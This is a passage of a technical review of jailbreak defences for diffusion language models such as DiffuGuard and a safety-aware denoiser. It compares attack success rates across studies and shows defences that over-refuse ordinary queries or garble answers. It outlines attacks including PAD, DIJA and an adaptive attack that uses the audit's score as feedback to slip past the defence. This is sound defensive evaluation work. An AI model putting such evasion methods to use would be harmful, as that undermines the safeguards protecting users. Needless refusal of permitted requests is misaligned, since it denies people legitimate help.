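The harmless requests in a test should include messages from real users. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested eleven defences on six open-weight models. With a perplexity filter on, the models fully refused 43% to 45% of ordinary queries from Open Assistant, a collection of real conversations, compared with 2% to 3% when undefended. With the same filter, they fully refused 12% to 20% of XSTest's harmless questions. The difference is probably because XSTest's questions are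 tidy English sentences, while real messages contain typing errors, fragments and code. DiffuGuard's test could miss a fault like this because language models wrote all 500 of its harmless requests.

Accuracy tests also failed to show that the perplexity filter rejects ordinary queries. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three models tested scored the same with the filter as without it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues recommend such filters as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because they preserve accuracy and add little delay. That advice is hard to accept when the filter rejects two in five ordinary queries, though a looser threshold might make it usable.

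Li and colleagues found that DiffuGuard lowered LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 74.68% to 71.65%, or about 40 questions out of roughly 1,300. Nearly all of the loss came from the randomness that DiffuGuard adds during drafting. With only the audit and repair running, accuracy was 74.53%, two questions fewer than with no defence. More randomness buys more safety, but at a rising price:

| Initial randomness, LLaDA | WildJailbreak attack success | GSM8K accuracy |
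|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (default) | 21.00% | 71.65% |
| 0.6 | 14.55% | 70.74% |
| 0.9 | 13.35% | 67.25% |

The first increase looks like a good bargain and the second a poor one.

The audit and repair did almost no harm to answers on these problems, but the repair probably never ran on them, so the result doesn't show that a repair leaves a good answer intact. If the audit flags a share $f$ of harmless requests and a repair ruins a share $d$ of the answers it touches, the defence ruins a share $fd$ of all answers to harmless requests. With $f=5\%$ and $d=60\%$, for instance, 3% of harmless requests would get a ruined answer. An evaluator can measure $d$ directly by forcing a repair on every harmless request.

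These side effects can differ greatly between models. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests, Self-Defend, which makes the model examine a request before answering, left Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score at 81% but cut Mistral 7B's from 55% to 1%. An operator therefore has to run the tests on the model it will deploy.

Researchers usually measure fluency by perplexity, but repetitive text can also have low perplexity because it is easy to predict. On MDLM, an older diffusion model, the denoiser lowered perplexity from 49.0 to 34.6, while a score for similarity to reference answers fell from 0.555 to 0.537. The text may have become smoother or merely more repetitive. Perplexities calculated by different methods aren't comparable. For LLaDA, Yusuf and colleagues gave the scoring model the words on both sides of each token, and perplexity without the defence was only 2.14.

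Time per answer is the most useful measure of delay. The denoiser increased it by 22% on LLaDA when active for 64 of 256 drafting steps, and by 59% when active for 192. SmoothLLM, which generates an answer to each of several altered copies of the prompt, raised delay and energy use by more than 400% on Llama 3.1 8B. A conditional repair needs separate timings for flagged and unflagged requests. DiffuGuard adds its eight repair steps only after the audit flags a request, so an average over ordinary traffic would understate the delay for flagged requests.

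Yusuf and colleagues also compared the denoiser with a method that develops eight drafts in parallel and keeps the promising ones. On 100 prompts, the denoiser took 18 minutes and left 33 unsafe answers, while the other method took 8.7 hours and left 32.

### A procedure before deployment

Pratap and colleagues condense their study into an audit that an operator can run before trusting a defence:

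1. Write down the assumption on which the defence depends.
2. Do the arithmetic that could rule it out.
3. Report harm as well as protection.
4. Try at least one kind of attack that takes several turns of conversation.

Before looking at the data in their own study, they also predicted what the results would look like if each assumption failed. They predicted that if DiffuGuard's assumption about a harmful core and its disguise failed for some type of jailbreak, the audit would not change attack success. It made no difference on WildJailbreak prompts.

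Some defences answer several altered copies of a prompt, take a majority vote and offer a statistical guarantee. Even if all $N$ copies agree, the lower end of a 95% interval for the majority's true share is $0.025^{1/N}$. This is 0.48 for five copies and 0.54 for six, so a vote over five can never establish a majority at that confidence. For an audit, a similarly short calculation gives the number of harmless requests it would flag each day.

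On the third step, Pratap and colleagues report that attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it in 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence. The largest rise was for Microsoft's Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, from 24 successes in 100 to 38. They give a p-value of about 0.03 for this rise. That is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce one or two such results in 30 comparisons.

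Five of the eleven rises occurred under filters that either refuse a prompt or pass it on unchanged. Such a filter can't make a model's answers more harmful, so something else must have differed between the runs. One of the five, a rise from 0 to 11 successes for DeepSeek-R1, is too large to be chance. Repeating the undefended run would show how much the baseline varies between runs.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues have better evidence that a defence can backfire. When Llama 3.1 8B paraphrased each request before answering it, the share of openly harmful requests it accepted rose from 7.5% to 31.5%. An evaluator can check for similar damage in an audit-and-repair system by saving each draft with its repair and having a judge count how many safe drafts became harmful.

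The last step matters because results from single messages transfer poorly to conversations. None of Pratap and colleagues' 100 single-message attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1. When they spread harmful requests over four turns, the attacks succeeded in 75.7% of conversations, even with a monitor in place. The four-turn attacks succeeded only 5.0% of the time against the Allen Institute's OLMo 3.1, which had also resisted every single-message attack. Li and colleagues tested DiffuGuard only on single messages. If no single message in a conversation contains the harmful request, DiffuGuard's audit would have no core to compare with the full prompt.

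## How much attack success remains when the defence works alone

Li and colleagues write in the abstract of *DiffuGuard* that their defence cuts attack success from 47.9% to 14.7%, averaged over four diffusion models and six attack settings. The 14.7% is for DiffuGuard plus a self-reminder in the system prompt. DiffuGuard alone left attack success at 27.8%, a figure that appears only in the body of the paper. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) repeats the 14.7% without mentioning the self-reminder.

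The paper reports that attack success falls from 96.8% to 27.9% for PAD and DIJA, the two attacks that fix parts of a diffusion model's answer in advance. The lower figure again includes the self-reminder. With DiffuGuard alone, the separate results for the two attacks average 46.6%.

### Results on four models

Each model wrote 128-token answers over 64 steps, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The table shows attack success (%) without and then with DiffuGuard, with no self-reminder in either case.

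| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | MMaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak prompts | 23.95 → 21.00 | 27.40 → 24.65 | 72.75 → 61.55 | 3.30 → 2.35 |
| JailbreakBench prompts | 27.33 → 22.67 | 25.67 → 22.67 | 53.33 → 41.67 | 7.33 → 5.00 |
| AutoDAN | 39.23 → 31.54 | 41.73 → 36.92 | 24.81 → 6.35 | 0 → 0 |
| GCG | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 27.40 → 17.41 | 0 → 0 |
| PAD | 93.65 → 59.62 | 87.69 → 56.15 | 99.23 → 61.54 | 99.23 → 31.15 |
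| DIJA | 98.65 → 51.92 | 97.88 → 51.54 | 98.85 → 53.85 | 99.23 → 6.94 |
| Average | 47.14 → 31.13 | 46.73 → 31.99 | 62.73 → 40.40 | 34.85 → 7.57 |

PAD and DIJA account for about five sixths of the average improvement. On the other four rows, average attack success fell only from 23.4% to 18.4%. The defence would therefore lower attack success by about five percentage points on a chat service that doesn't let users place text inside the model's answer, compared with about twenty points on average across all rows.

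Against ordinary jailbreaks, the choice of model mattered more than the defence. MMaDA, a model that handles both text and images, gave harmful answers to 61.55% of the WildJailbreak prompts with DiffuGuard running. With no defence, LLaDA did so for 23.95% and Dream for 3.30%. Li and colleagues suspect that Dream's resistance comes from Qwen2.5, the autoregressive model whose weights it started from. They attribute MMaDA's weakness to heavy training for long reasoning without comparable safety training, but they tested neither explanation.

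### What audit and repair contribute

DiffuGuard does two things, and the results above combine them. Besides auditing and repairing the first block, it adds randomness to the choice of which predicted tokens to keep at each drafting step. Normally the sampling program keeps the predictions with the highest confidence $c_i$. DiffuGuard instead ranks them by

$$(1-\alpha_n)\,c_i + \alpha_n R_i, \qquad \alpha_n = \alpha_0\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\right),$$

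where $R_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $n$ is the current step and $N$ is the number of steps. The weight on randomness starts at $\alpha_0$ (0.3 for LLaDA, 0.7 for Dream) and shrinks to zero by the last step.

Suppose the bakery's chatbot predicts "Sure" at one position with confidence 0.80 and "Sorry" at another with confidence 0.70, and the program can keep only one. The ordinary rule always keeps "Sure". With $\alpha_n = 0.3$, the program keeps "Sorry" whenever its random number is at least 0.23 higher than the one for "Sure", which happens 29% of the time. Halfway through drafting, the chance of keeping "Sorry" has dropped to about 9%.

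The ablation removes one component at a time to separate the effect of this randomness from the effects of the audit and repair. All figures are attack success rates (%).

| Model and attack | No defence | Randomness only | Audit and repair only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, WildJailbreak | 23.95 | 21.00 | 23.95 | 21.00 |
| LLaDA, PAD | 93.65 | 90.00 | 63.08 | 59.62 |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 98.65 | 98.08 | 51.92 | 51.92 |
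| Dream, WildJailbreak | 3.30 | 2.35 | 3.30 | 2.35 |
| Dream, PAD | 99.23 | 98.08 | 34.62 | 34.04 |
| Dream, DIJA | 99.23 | 80.19 | 8.08 | 7.71 |

On LLaDA, adding audit and repair to the randomness lowered PAD's success rate from 90.00% to 59.62% and DIJA's from 98.08% to 51.92%. Without the randomness, audit and repair lowered the rates by almost the same amount. On WildJailbreak, audit and repair had no effect, and the small gain came entirely from the randomness.

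The effects of two defences don't simply add up. When Dream was attacked with DIJA, randomness alone reduced attack success by 19 percentage points, but by only 0.4 points when audit and repair were already running. A likely reason is that the repair discards nine tenths of the draft that the randomness had shaped.

The ablation also covers AutoDAN, which searches automatically for fluent jailbreak prompts. On LLaDA, AutoDAN succeeded 16.73% of the time against the full defence in the ablation, but 31.54% of the time in the main results. The lower figure exactly matches the main result for DiffuGuard plus the self-reminder, so the AutoDAN runs in the ablation probably included the self-reminder. Switching off audit and repair in those runs didn't change the rate, so there is no sign that these steps helped against AutoDAN either.

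Li and colleagues similarly describe randomness as the defence against ready-made jailbreak prompts, and audit and repair as the defence against attacks on the diffusion process itself. Their data support a narrower description of audit and repair, as a defence against PAD and DIJA only.

### Independent tests

Yusuf and colleagues ran DiffuGuard as a baseline for their own defence, using DiffuGuard's main generation settings, including the 128-token blocks, and HarmBench's classifier as the judge. On WildJailbreak requests, PAD succeeded against LLaDA 45.6% of the time without DiffuGuard and 46.4% with it, while DIJA's success rate fell from 59.5% to 51.7%. Results were similar on LLaDA-1.5, where PAD rose from 43.6% to 45.2% and DIJA fell from 64.3% to 53.5%.

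They also built DIJA prompts from four other collections of harmful requests. The table shows DIJA's success rate (%) without and then with DiffuGuard.

| Source of the requests | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 59.5 → 51.7 | 61.7 → 6.4 |
| AdvBench | 83.1 → 74.6 | 84.6 → 6.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 78.0 → 78.0 | 84.0 → 81.0 |
| HarmBench | 53.5 → 54.0 | 56.2 → 51.5 |
| StrongREJECT | 85.3 → 82.4 | 87.5 → 87.5 |

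On Dream, DiffuGuard stopped about nine in ten attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in two collections of harmful requests, and almost none in the other three. The model, attack and judge were the same throughout. The kinds of request differ too little between collections to plausibly explain this split, so the audit may have fired on some collections and not on others. Yusuf and colleagues don't report how often it fired.

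Lee and colleagues got a different pattern. They used 32-token blocks and averaged the verdicts of two judges, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Besides DIJA, they tried a fixed jailbreak passage attached to the request (Prefix) and a persuasive rewording of the request (PAP). These are the success rates (%) for JailbreakBench requests:

| Attack | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 32.7 → 14.1 | 0.0 → 35.4 |
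| PAP | 6.2 → 9.8 | 19.8 → 34.7 |
| DIJA | 85.5 → 76.5 | 35.8 → 56.7 |
| Average | 41.4 → 33.5 | 18.5 → 42.2 |

DiffuGuard helped LLaDA and apparently made Dream much less safe. The averages moved in the same directions for requests from HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

The Prefix result on LLaDA is the best evidence that DiffuGuard can help against a jailbreak that doesn't touch the model's answer. This fits how the audit works, because a fixed passage attached to a plain request separates cleanly into template and core. PAP's persuasive rewordings don't, and DiffuGuard didn't help against them. But Lee and colleagues didn't test DiffuGuard's two parts separately, so the randomness may account for some of the improvement.

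Under Prefix, attack success on Dream rose from 0.0% without a defence to 35.4% with DiffuGuard. None of the undefended model's answers was broken, but 89.0% were broken with DiffuGuard. This would happen if the audit reacted to the jailbreak passage even though the model had already refused, and the repair then replaced a good refusal with fragments. The judges rated many of those fragments as harmful. Gpt-oss flagged 42.0% of all answers, but only 11% were intact, so at least 31 of the 42 percentage points came from broken text. Some of that text may still contain usable harmful detail, and only a human reader could tell how much.

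Under DIJA, attack success on Dream fell from 64.3% to 60.0% with Llama Guard 4 as the judge, but rose from 7.3% to 53.3% with gpt-oss. The reported increase in the two judges' average therefore comes entirely from gpt-oss.

A later paper, *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026), tested two versions of DiffuGuard on Dream with 100 HarmBench requests. In the full version, the repair could overwrite text that the attacker had fixed in the answer. In the limited version, it could change only positions that had started out blank. The table gives attack success (%) according to HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, and the perplexity of the answers.

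| Attack and defence | HarmBench's classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIJA, no defence | 82.0 | 80.7 | 11.4 |
| DIJA, limited repair | 69.3 | 81.3 | 46.6 |
| DIJA, full repair | 33.3 | 84.0 | 537 |
| PAD, no defence | 51.7 | 64.0 | 8.5 |
| PAD, limited repair | 49.0 | 63.3 | 8.8 |
| PAD, full repair | 12.0 | 70.0 | 687 |

According to HarmBench's classifier, full repair stopped most of the attacks and limited repair stopped few, but according to Llama Guard, neither helped. The perplexity suggests that full repair worked largely by damaging the text badly. Full repair also raised the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions from 55.5% to 64.1%.

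### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement exists even without a defence. On AdvBench requests, PAD succeeded against undefended Dream 99.23% of the time in Li and colleagues' tests and 18.5% of the time in Yusuf and colleagues'. Differences in how the groups judged success can't explain all of this gap. Human reviewers for the DiffuGuard paper found no attempt to refuse in 90% of the undefended answers they read, while Yusuf and colleagues found stock refusal phrases in about 58% of theirs. Their phrase detector makes mistakes, but the difference is wide enough to mean that Dream was writing different answers. The two groups must have built the PAD prompts or run the model differently, though their papers don't show which.

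Yusuf and colleagues used the same 128-token blocks as the original, so block length doesn't explain the weak results in the first re-test. Lee and colleagues' shorter blocks could have contributed to their results, but were probably not the main cause, because DIJA's success rate on LLaDA fell about as much with them (9.0 percentage points) as in Yusuf and colleagues' two best cases with 128-token blocks (7.8 and 8.5 points).

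**The judge** matters greatly on Dream, where DiffuGuard produces so much broken text. Judges can differ even more than they did here. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured a 96.0% success rate for attacks written in rarely used languages when they matched keywords, but 2.7% when they used a language model as the judge. On LLaDA, however, the choice of judge probably explains little of the difference between Li and colleagues' result and Yusuf and colleagues' result. For DIJA with AdvBench requests, Li and colleagues measured a fall of nearly 47 points, while Yusuf and colleagues measured a fall of about 8 points with both of their judges (from 83.1% to 74.6% with HarmBench's classifier and from 82.7% to 75.0% with Llama Guard 3).

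That gap can't come from the requests either, because both groups took them from AdvBench. The finished attack prompts may still have differed, since a language model writes the text that DIJA fixes in the answer. A small change in wording could move a prompt across the audit's threshold.

That leaves **implementation**, for which there is direct evidence. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues changed PAD's success rate on Dream from 49.0% to 12.0%, by one judge's count, by switching between two reasonable readings of the same method, one limited and one full. The two versions also used different audit thresholds, and the number of times the model ran suggests that this mattered a lot. DiffuGuard's audit should need one extra run of the model per answer, and its repair eight more. Under PAD, the undefended model averaged 116 runs, the limited version 117 and the full version 125. So under PAD the limited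 version's repair apparently never ran, while the full version's ran every time. The PAD comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether a repair should overwrite the attacker's text. Under DIJA, the same arithmetic suggests that the limited version repaired just over half of the answers.

An audit that rarely triggered a repair would also explain why PAD's success rate on LLaDA barely changed in the first re-test. This is a guess, but anyone with the logs could check it by counting the repairs. Each group also had to devise its own way of splitting a prompt into core and template, which affects the audit's score.

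Lee and colleagues' version of DiffuGuard behaved differently from the original. It cut LLaDA's accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K from 82.5% to 12.7%, whereas Li and colleagues reported a loss of about three percentage points. Added randomness is unlikely to explain so large a drop, because accuracy fell only to 63.91% when Li and colleagues chose the tokens to keep entirely at random. The repair may have been running on ordinary mathematics problems, where blanking the start of a solution and banning its original numbers would ruin the answer. Lee and colleagues write that they used the default configuration, but their reference to the table of settings is broken, so readers can't check which settings they used.

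When Li and colleagues scored PAD on Dream with Llama Guard 3, attack success fell from 70.38% to 19.42%, apparently with the self-reminder on. The self-reminder can't be responsible for much of that fall, because it barely affected PAD on Dream when used alone. In the latest study, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues used the same classifier but found no fall on Dream with either version of the defence. Running the original public code on the re-testers' prompts, and the re-testers' code on the original prompts, would show where the difference lies.

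Until someone does this, the original figures are a poor guide to what a new installation would achieve. For LLaDA under DIJA, results in the first two re-tests ranged from no improvement to a fall of nine percentage points in attack success. For PAD on LLaDA, the first re-test showed no benefit. The large effect on Dream under DIJA reappeared, but only for some requests and, in the later study, only according to one of two judges.

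### Attackers who know about the defence

All the tests so far used attacks designed without DiffuGuard in mind. Li and colleagues also tried three stronger variants of PAD. The table gives attack success (%) without and then with the defence, and what the attacker needs.

| Variant of PAD | What the attacker needs | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing about the defence | 93.65 → 24.42 | 99.23 → 37.31 |
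| Five attempts per prompt | Nothing about the defence | 98.85 → 35.96 | 100 → 40.38 |
| Tuned against the audit | The model's weights and the audit's formula | 88.27 → 44.42 | 95.96 → 65.96 |
| Rewritten using feedback | The audit's score for each attempt | 98.84 → 65.58 | 98.27 → 84.62 |

These tests almost certainly included the self-reminder, because their starting figures of 24.42% and 37.31% match the main results for DiffuGuard plus the self-reminder. With DiffuGuard alone, the original PAD attack still succeeded 59.62% of the time on LLaDA. An attacker with feedback would presumably succeed against DiffuGuard alone more often than the 65.58% in the table.

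Five attempts per prompt on LLaDA succeeded on only 36% of prompts, compared with the 75% expected if each attempt had an independent 24.42% chance. Because the audit scores only the prompt, a prompt flagged once should be flagged on every attempt. Each new attempt then has to get past another repair, and some prompts apparently never do. More attempts could still help. When Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 answers to each unchanged request from ordinary open-weight models, they measured 50% attack success with a language model as the judge.

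Knowledge of the audit helped the attacker much more. DiffuGuard stopped 74% of the original PAD attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on LLaDA, and 62% on Dream. When PAD had feedback, those figures fell to 34% and 14%. Li and colleagues conclude that DiffuGuard "maintains robust defensive capabilities" in these tests, which is hard to accept for Dream, where five in six attacks with feedback got through. The defence still helped on LLaDA, but attacks succeeded more than two and a half times as often with feedback as without it.

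On LLaDA, the original PAD attack succeeded 30.58% of the time against the self-reminder alone. If rewriting the prompts had only disabled the audit, attack success should have stayed near that level, but it reached 65.58%. The rewriting therefore probably weakened the self-reminder too.

A company offering a chatbot wouldn't show users the audit's score, but anyone can download LLaDA or Dream, compute the score on their own copy, and send the finished prompt to a service that runs the same model. They wouldn't know exactly how the service separates core from template, so their scores might be less accurate. A service that had further trained its own private version would be harder to imitate.

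These results are also closer to a minimum for attack success than to a worst case. Li and colleagues call their adaptive attacks straightforward, and all three start from PAD. None targets the repair or exploits the fact that DiffuGuard checks only the first block.

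## Adding guidance during generation

Guidance acts while the model generates text and DiffuGuard's repair acts afterwards, so an operator can run both. Running both may waste computation if one stops only attacks that the other would also stop.

### How to tell whether two defences combine

The marginal effect of a defence is the fall in attack success when an operator adds it to a defence that is already running. Guidance and repair have two marginal effects, one for each order:

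$$\text{guidance added to repair} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{repair}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{both}}$$

$$\text{repair added to guidance} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{guidance}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{both}}$$

A paper that reports results for only one of the two defences on its own can make the pair look better than it is. If repair does nothing and guidance works well, adding guidance to repair will greatly reduce attack success, but guidance alone would have done just as well.

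It also helps to know what would remain if the two defences failed independently. To get this prediction, multiply the undefended attack success rate by the fraction of attacks that survives each defence alone:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{predicted}} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{none}}\times\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{guidance}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{none}}}\times\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{repair}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{none}}}.$$

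Suppose 80 of 100 disguised requests get the recipe out of the bakery's chatbot with no defence, 40 with guidance alone, and 20 with repair alone. Guidance lets through half of the 80 and repair lets through a quarter, so the prediction for both together is 80 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 10. If 20 requests succeed with both, guidance has added nothing to repair. If only two succeed, each defence is probably making the other more effective.

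A residual above the prediction doesn't prove that the defences interfere with each other, because some attacks may be harder to stop than others. Suppose 40 of the 80 successful requests are weak and 40 are strong, and each defence independently stops 90% of the weak ones and 10% of the strong ones. Each defence alone lets 40 requests through, so the prediction for both together is 20. In fact, about 33 would get through, nearly all of them strong.

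The comparison should also be made separately for each attack. If guidance stopped every PAD attack and no DIJA attack, and repair did the reverse, each would let through an average of 50%. Multiplying those averages would predict that 25% get through when the two are combined, but the combination would stop every attack.

### The Safety-Aware Denoiser

Yusuf and colleagues adapted their Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD) from a method for image generators. It needs no training. The operator supplies a collection of unsafe reference texts, and at each early drafting step the software does the following:

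1. It takes the model's usual predictions, which give every token a probability at every blank.
2. It compares the draft with each reference text and gives the closer ones more weight. The weighted average of the references shows which tokens would fill each blank if the answer were one of these unsafe texts.
3. It calculates one number for how closely the draft resembles the collection as a whole.
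4. It lowers the probability of tokens that are more common in the unsafe average than in the model's own predictions, and raises the others. The number from step 3 sets the size of the change.
5. The ordinary sampling program then chooses which tokens to keep.

The mathematics behind this is short. Assume that every training text is either safe or unsafe. Let $\mathbf{x}_t$ be the unfinished draft, $\mathbf{x}_0$ the finished text, and $u$ the probability that a text that looks like this draft is unsafe. The model's prediction is a mixture of two predictions, one learned from each kind of text:

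$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}_0\mid\mathbf{x}_t] = (1-u)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[\mathbf{x}_0\mid\mathbf{x}_t] + u\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}[\mathbf{x}_0\mid\mathbf{x}_t].$$

Solving for the safe part gives the safe-denoiser identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[\mathbf{x}_0\mid\mathbf{x}_t] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}_0\mid\mathbf{x}_t] + \beta^*\left(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}_0\mid\mathbf{x}_t]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}[\mathbf{x}_0\mid\mathbf{x}_t]\right), \qquad \beta^*=\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

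For text, each $\mathbb{E}$ lists the token probabilities for every blank. Suppose the bakery's chatbot gives "butter" a probability of 0.3 and "shop" 0.7 at one blank. In recipes, the probabilities at that blank would be 0.9 for "butter" and 0.1 for "shop". If one in five texts that fit the draft is a recipe, then $\beta^* = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. The safe probability of "butter" is 0.3 + 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.9) = 0.15, and that of "shop" is 0.85.

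### Where the working version departs from the identity

The identity is exact, but nobody can calculate its terms exactly, because finding $\beta^*$ would require comparing the draft with all the safe text in the training data. Yusuf and colleagues keep only the unsafe half of that ratio and multiply it by a constant $\eta$ that they tune by trial and error. The result doesn't distinguish a draft that resembles only the unsafe texts from one that resembles safe and unsafe texts alike.

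The exact way of comparing a draft with a reference also fails in practice. Under the model's own masking process, a reference text $\mathbf{x}^{(n)}$ could have produced the draft with probability

$$q_t(\mathbf{x}_t\mid\mathbf{x}^{(n)}) = \alpha_t^{\,m}\,(1-\alpha_t)^{\,b},$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the chance that a token is still visible at that stage, $m$ is the number of visible tokens that match and $b$ is the number of blanks. If even one visible token disagrees, the probability is zero. The model writes its own sentences, so within a few steps no reference would have any weight left.

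The working version therefore gives a mismatch a small factor instead of zero, roughly one divided by the vocabulary size. It also averages the log score over the reference's length, because otherwise $\beta$ would be too close to zero to have any effect. Averaging makes the comparison much less selective. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 128-token reference, one more matching token raises a reference's weight by only about 9%, so the unsafe average probably reflects the common words and style of the whole collection more than the few texts closest to the draft.

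SAD's effect varied with the size and content of its reference collection. On LLaDA's base version, it lowered the share of unsafe continuations of toxic text from 20.8% to 14.6% with 500 or 1,000 references, but only to 16.2% with 5,000. Yusuf and colleagues think the extra texts diluted the relevant ones. In a separate run that started from 19.8%, references from the same source as the test prompts lowered the rate to 14.8%, while references from a collection of hate speech lowered it only to 17.6%.

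When drafting starts, the draft is completely blank, so it has no mismatches with any reference and gets the highest possible resemblance score, about 1. The software multiplies this score by $\eta$, which was 2 for LLaDA in the jailbreak tests. The first push is therefore the same size for a harmless prompt as for a jailbreak. With no prompt, the exact $\beta^*$ at this point would be the ratio of unsafe to safe text in the training data, which the theory assumes is far below 1.

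Such a large $\beta$ would break the identity as written. With $\beta = 2$, the probability of "butter" in the bakery example would be 0.3 + 2 × (0.3 − 0.9) = −0.9. The working version avoids negative probabilities by applying the correction to logarithms:

$$p_{\text{SAD}} \propto \frac{p^{\,1+\beta}}{p_{\text{unsafe}}^{\,\beta}}.$$

This gives "butter" a probability of 0.17 when $\beta$ is 0.25, close to the exact value of 0.15, and about 0.001 when $\beta$ is 2. Pushes of that size may help explain why SAD almost eliminated LLaDA's stock refusals.

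The software applies the push only during a chosen window of steps. In the jailbreak tests, the window covered a little over a quarter of the 64 steps, starting from the blank draft. Later pushes improved safety little in the researchers' other tests, and longer windows made the text worse.

Yusuf and colleagues write in their abstract that SAD steers text towards "provably safe regions", but they also write that the working version is not a safety certificate. The second description is the accurate one, because they have no bound on how far the approximations move the result from the identity.

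### SAD combined with DiffuGuard

To test the combination, Yusuf and colleagues built PAD and DIJA attacks from WildJailbreak requests. The table gives attack success (%) measured by HarmBench's classifier. The last column is the independence prediction, calculated from the second, third and fourth columns.

| Model and attack | No defence | SAD | DiffuGuard | Both | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
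| LLaDA, PAD | 45.6 | 29.6 | 46.4 | 30.2 | 30.1 |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 59.5 | 57.4 | 51.7 | 50.9 | 49.9 |
| LLaDA-1.5, PAD | 43.6 | 29.0 | 45.2 | 28.6 | 30.1 |
| LLaDA-1.5, DIJA | 64.3 | 62.8 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 52.3 |
| Dream, PAD | 15.4 | 14.8 | 17.4 | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| Dream, DIJA | 61.7 | 54.8 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 5.7 |

On LLaDA under PAD, the result for both defences together is almost exactly what independence predicts, but this is very weak evidence that they act independently. DiffuGuard had no effect on its own, so the prediction is the same as SAD's result, and any pair in which one defence does nothing would match it. Adding SAD to DiffuGuard lowered attack success by 16.2 points, while adding DiffuGuard to SAD raised it by 0.6 points, which is probably noise. The results for DiffuGuard alone suggest that the repair hardly ever ran on these prompts. If so, this row doesn't test how guidance and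 repair interact.

Dream under DIJA is the opposite case, with repair contributing more than SAD. Adding repair to SAD lowered attack success by 51.7 points, while adding SAD to DiffuGuard lowered it by 3.3 points. Attack success with both defences was 3.1%, below the predicted 5.7%, so this is the one row where the two might be making each other more effective.

When Llama Guard 3 scores that row instead, adding SAD to DiffuGuard raises attack success on Dream under DIJA from 30.6% to 35.2%, even with the best-scoring SAD setting. In other researchers' tests, most of DiffuGuard's answers on Dream were broken text, so the two judges may have scored fragments differently. The evidence that the defences reinforce each other is therefore weak.

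Under DIJA on LLaDA, each defence helps a little, but about half of the attacks still succeed when the two are combined. SAD lowers the attack success rate by 2.1 points without DiffuGuard and by 0.8 points with it. Effects this small could result from how the researchers chose their settings, because the table gives the configuration with the lowest attack success under each defence. If someone tried six useless settings in independent runs of 500 prompts, each with a true success rate near 60%, the luckiest setting would look almost three points better than it was.

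A lucky choice of settings can't explain the 16-point effect under PAD, and the effect also appears with other requests. With no other defence on LLaDA, SAD lowered PAD's success rate by 10.5 points on requests from HarmBench, 14.2 on AdvBench and 17 on JailbreakBench. The effect was smallest on HarmBench, even though that test might have favoured SAD because the reference texts were answers to HarmBench requests. The size of the benefit depends on the judge. With DiffuGuard running on LLaDA, adding SAD lowered PAD's success rate on WildJailbreak requests by 16.2 points according to HarmBench's classifier and 6.0 according to Llama Guard.

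SAD probably does better against PAD than against DIJA because SAD can change only the blanks, and PAD leaves more of the content to be decided there. In the examples that Yusuf and colleagues print, the text that PAD fixes in the answer is short and generic, so the model's own early tokens largely determine the content. DIJA's fixed text includes whole sentences that already state the harmful plan, and the model fits its words around them.

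Yusuf and colleagues conclude that SAD is "complementary" to existing defences. SAD and DiffuGuard do cover different cases. SAD helps LLaDA against PAD and DiffuGuard helps Dream against DIJA, so an operator who can't predict the attack may want both. But "complementary" is misleading if it suggests that they reinforce each other on the same attack. Yusuf and colleagues cite the result that adding SAD to DiffuGuard lowered PAD's success rate on LLaDA-1.5 by a further 16.6 points. Adding DiffuGuard to SAD lowered it by only a further 0.4 points, so an operator who faced only that attack on that model could leave DiffuGuard out.

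The way the two defences work suggests why they don't reinforce each other more. SAD changes the probabilities after the model has computed its hidden states, so DiffuGuard's audit, which uses hidden states from the first drafting step, would flag the same prompts with or without SAD. When the audit flags a prompt, the repair discards nine tenths of the text that SAD steered. SAD stops steering long before the repair begins, so the new draft is unguided unless the software switches guidance on again.

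### Steering during the repair

The defence by Lee and colleagues steers the model's hidden states throughout drafting. When its classifier flags a draft, the defence blanks the first block and most of the prompt, and it keeps steering during the refill.

The steering uses two directions, which the researchers calculated in advance from WildJailbreak examples. The gating direction measures risk. To find it, they ran the model on harmful and harmless prompts followed by blank answers, averaged the hidden states over the blanks, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The steering direction points from compliance to refusal. To find it, they compared a refusal with a harmful answer to the same prompt, hiding 30% to 80% of each so that the direction would work on drafts at different stages.

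At each step $t$, the software averages the hidden states of the tokens written so far and projects the average onto the gating direction. The resulting score $s_t$ sets a gate between 0 and 1:

$$g_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{s_t-\tau}{\delta},\,0,\,1\right).$$

Below the threshold $\tau$ the gate is closed and the model writes normally. Above it, the gate opens gradually over a range of width $\delta$. On LLaDA the threshold is 7. If $\delta$ were 2, a score of 8 would open the gate halfway and a score of 9 would open it fully. The software then shifts the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_j$ of every position $j$ that is still blank:

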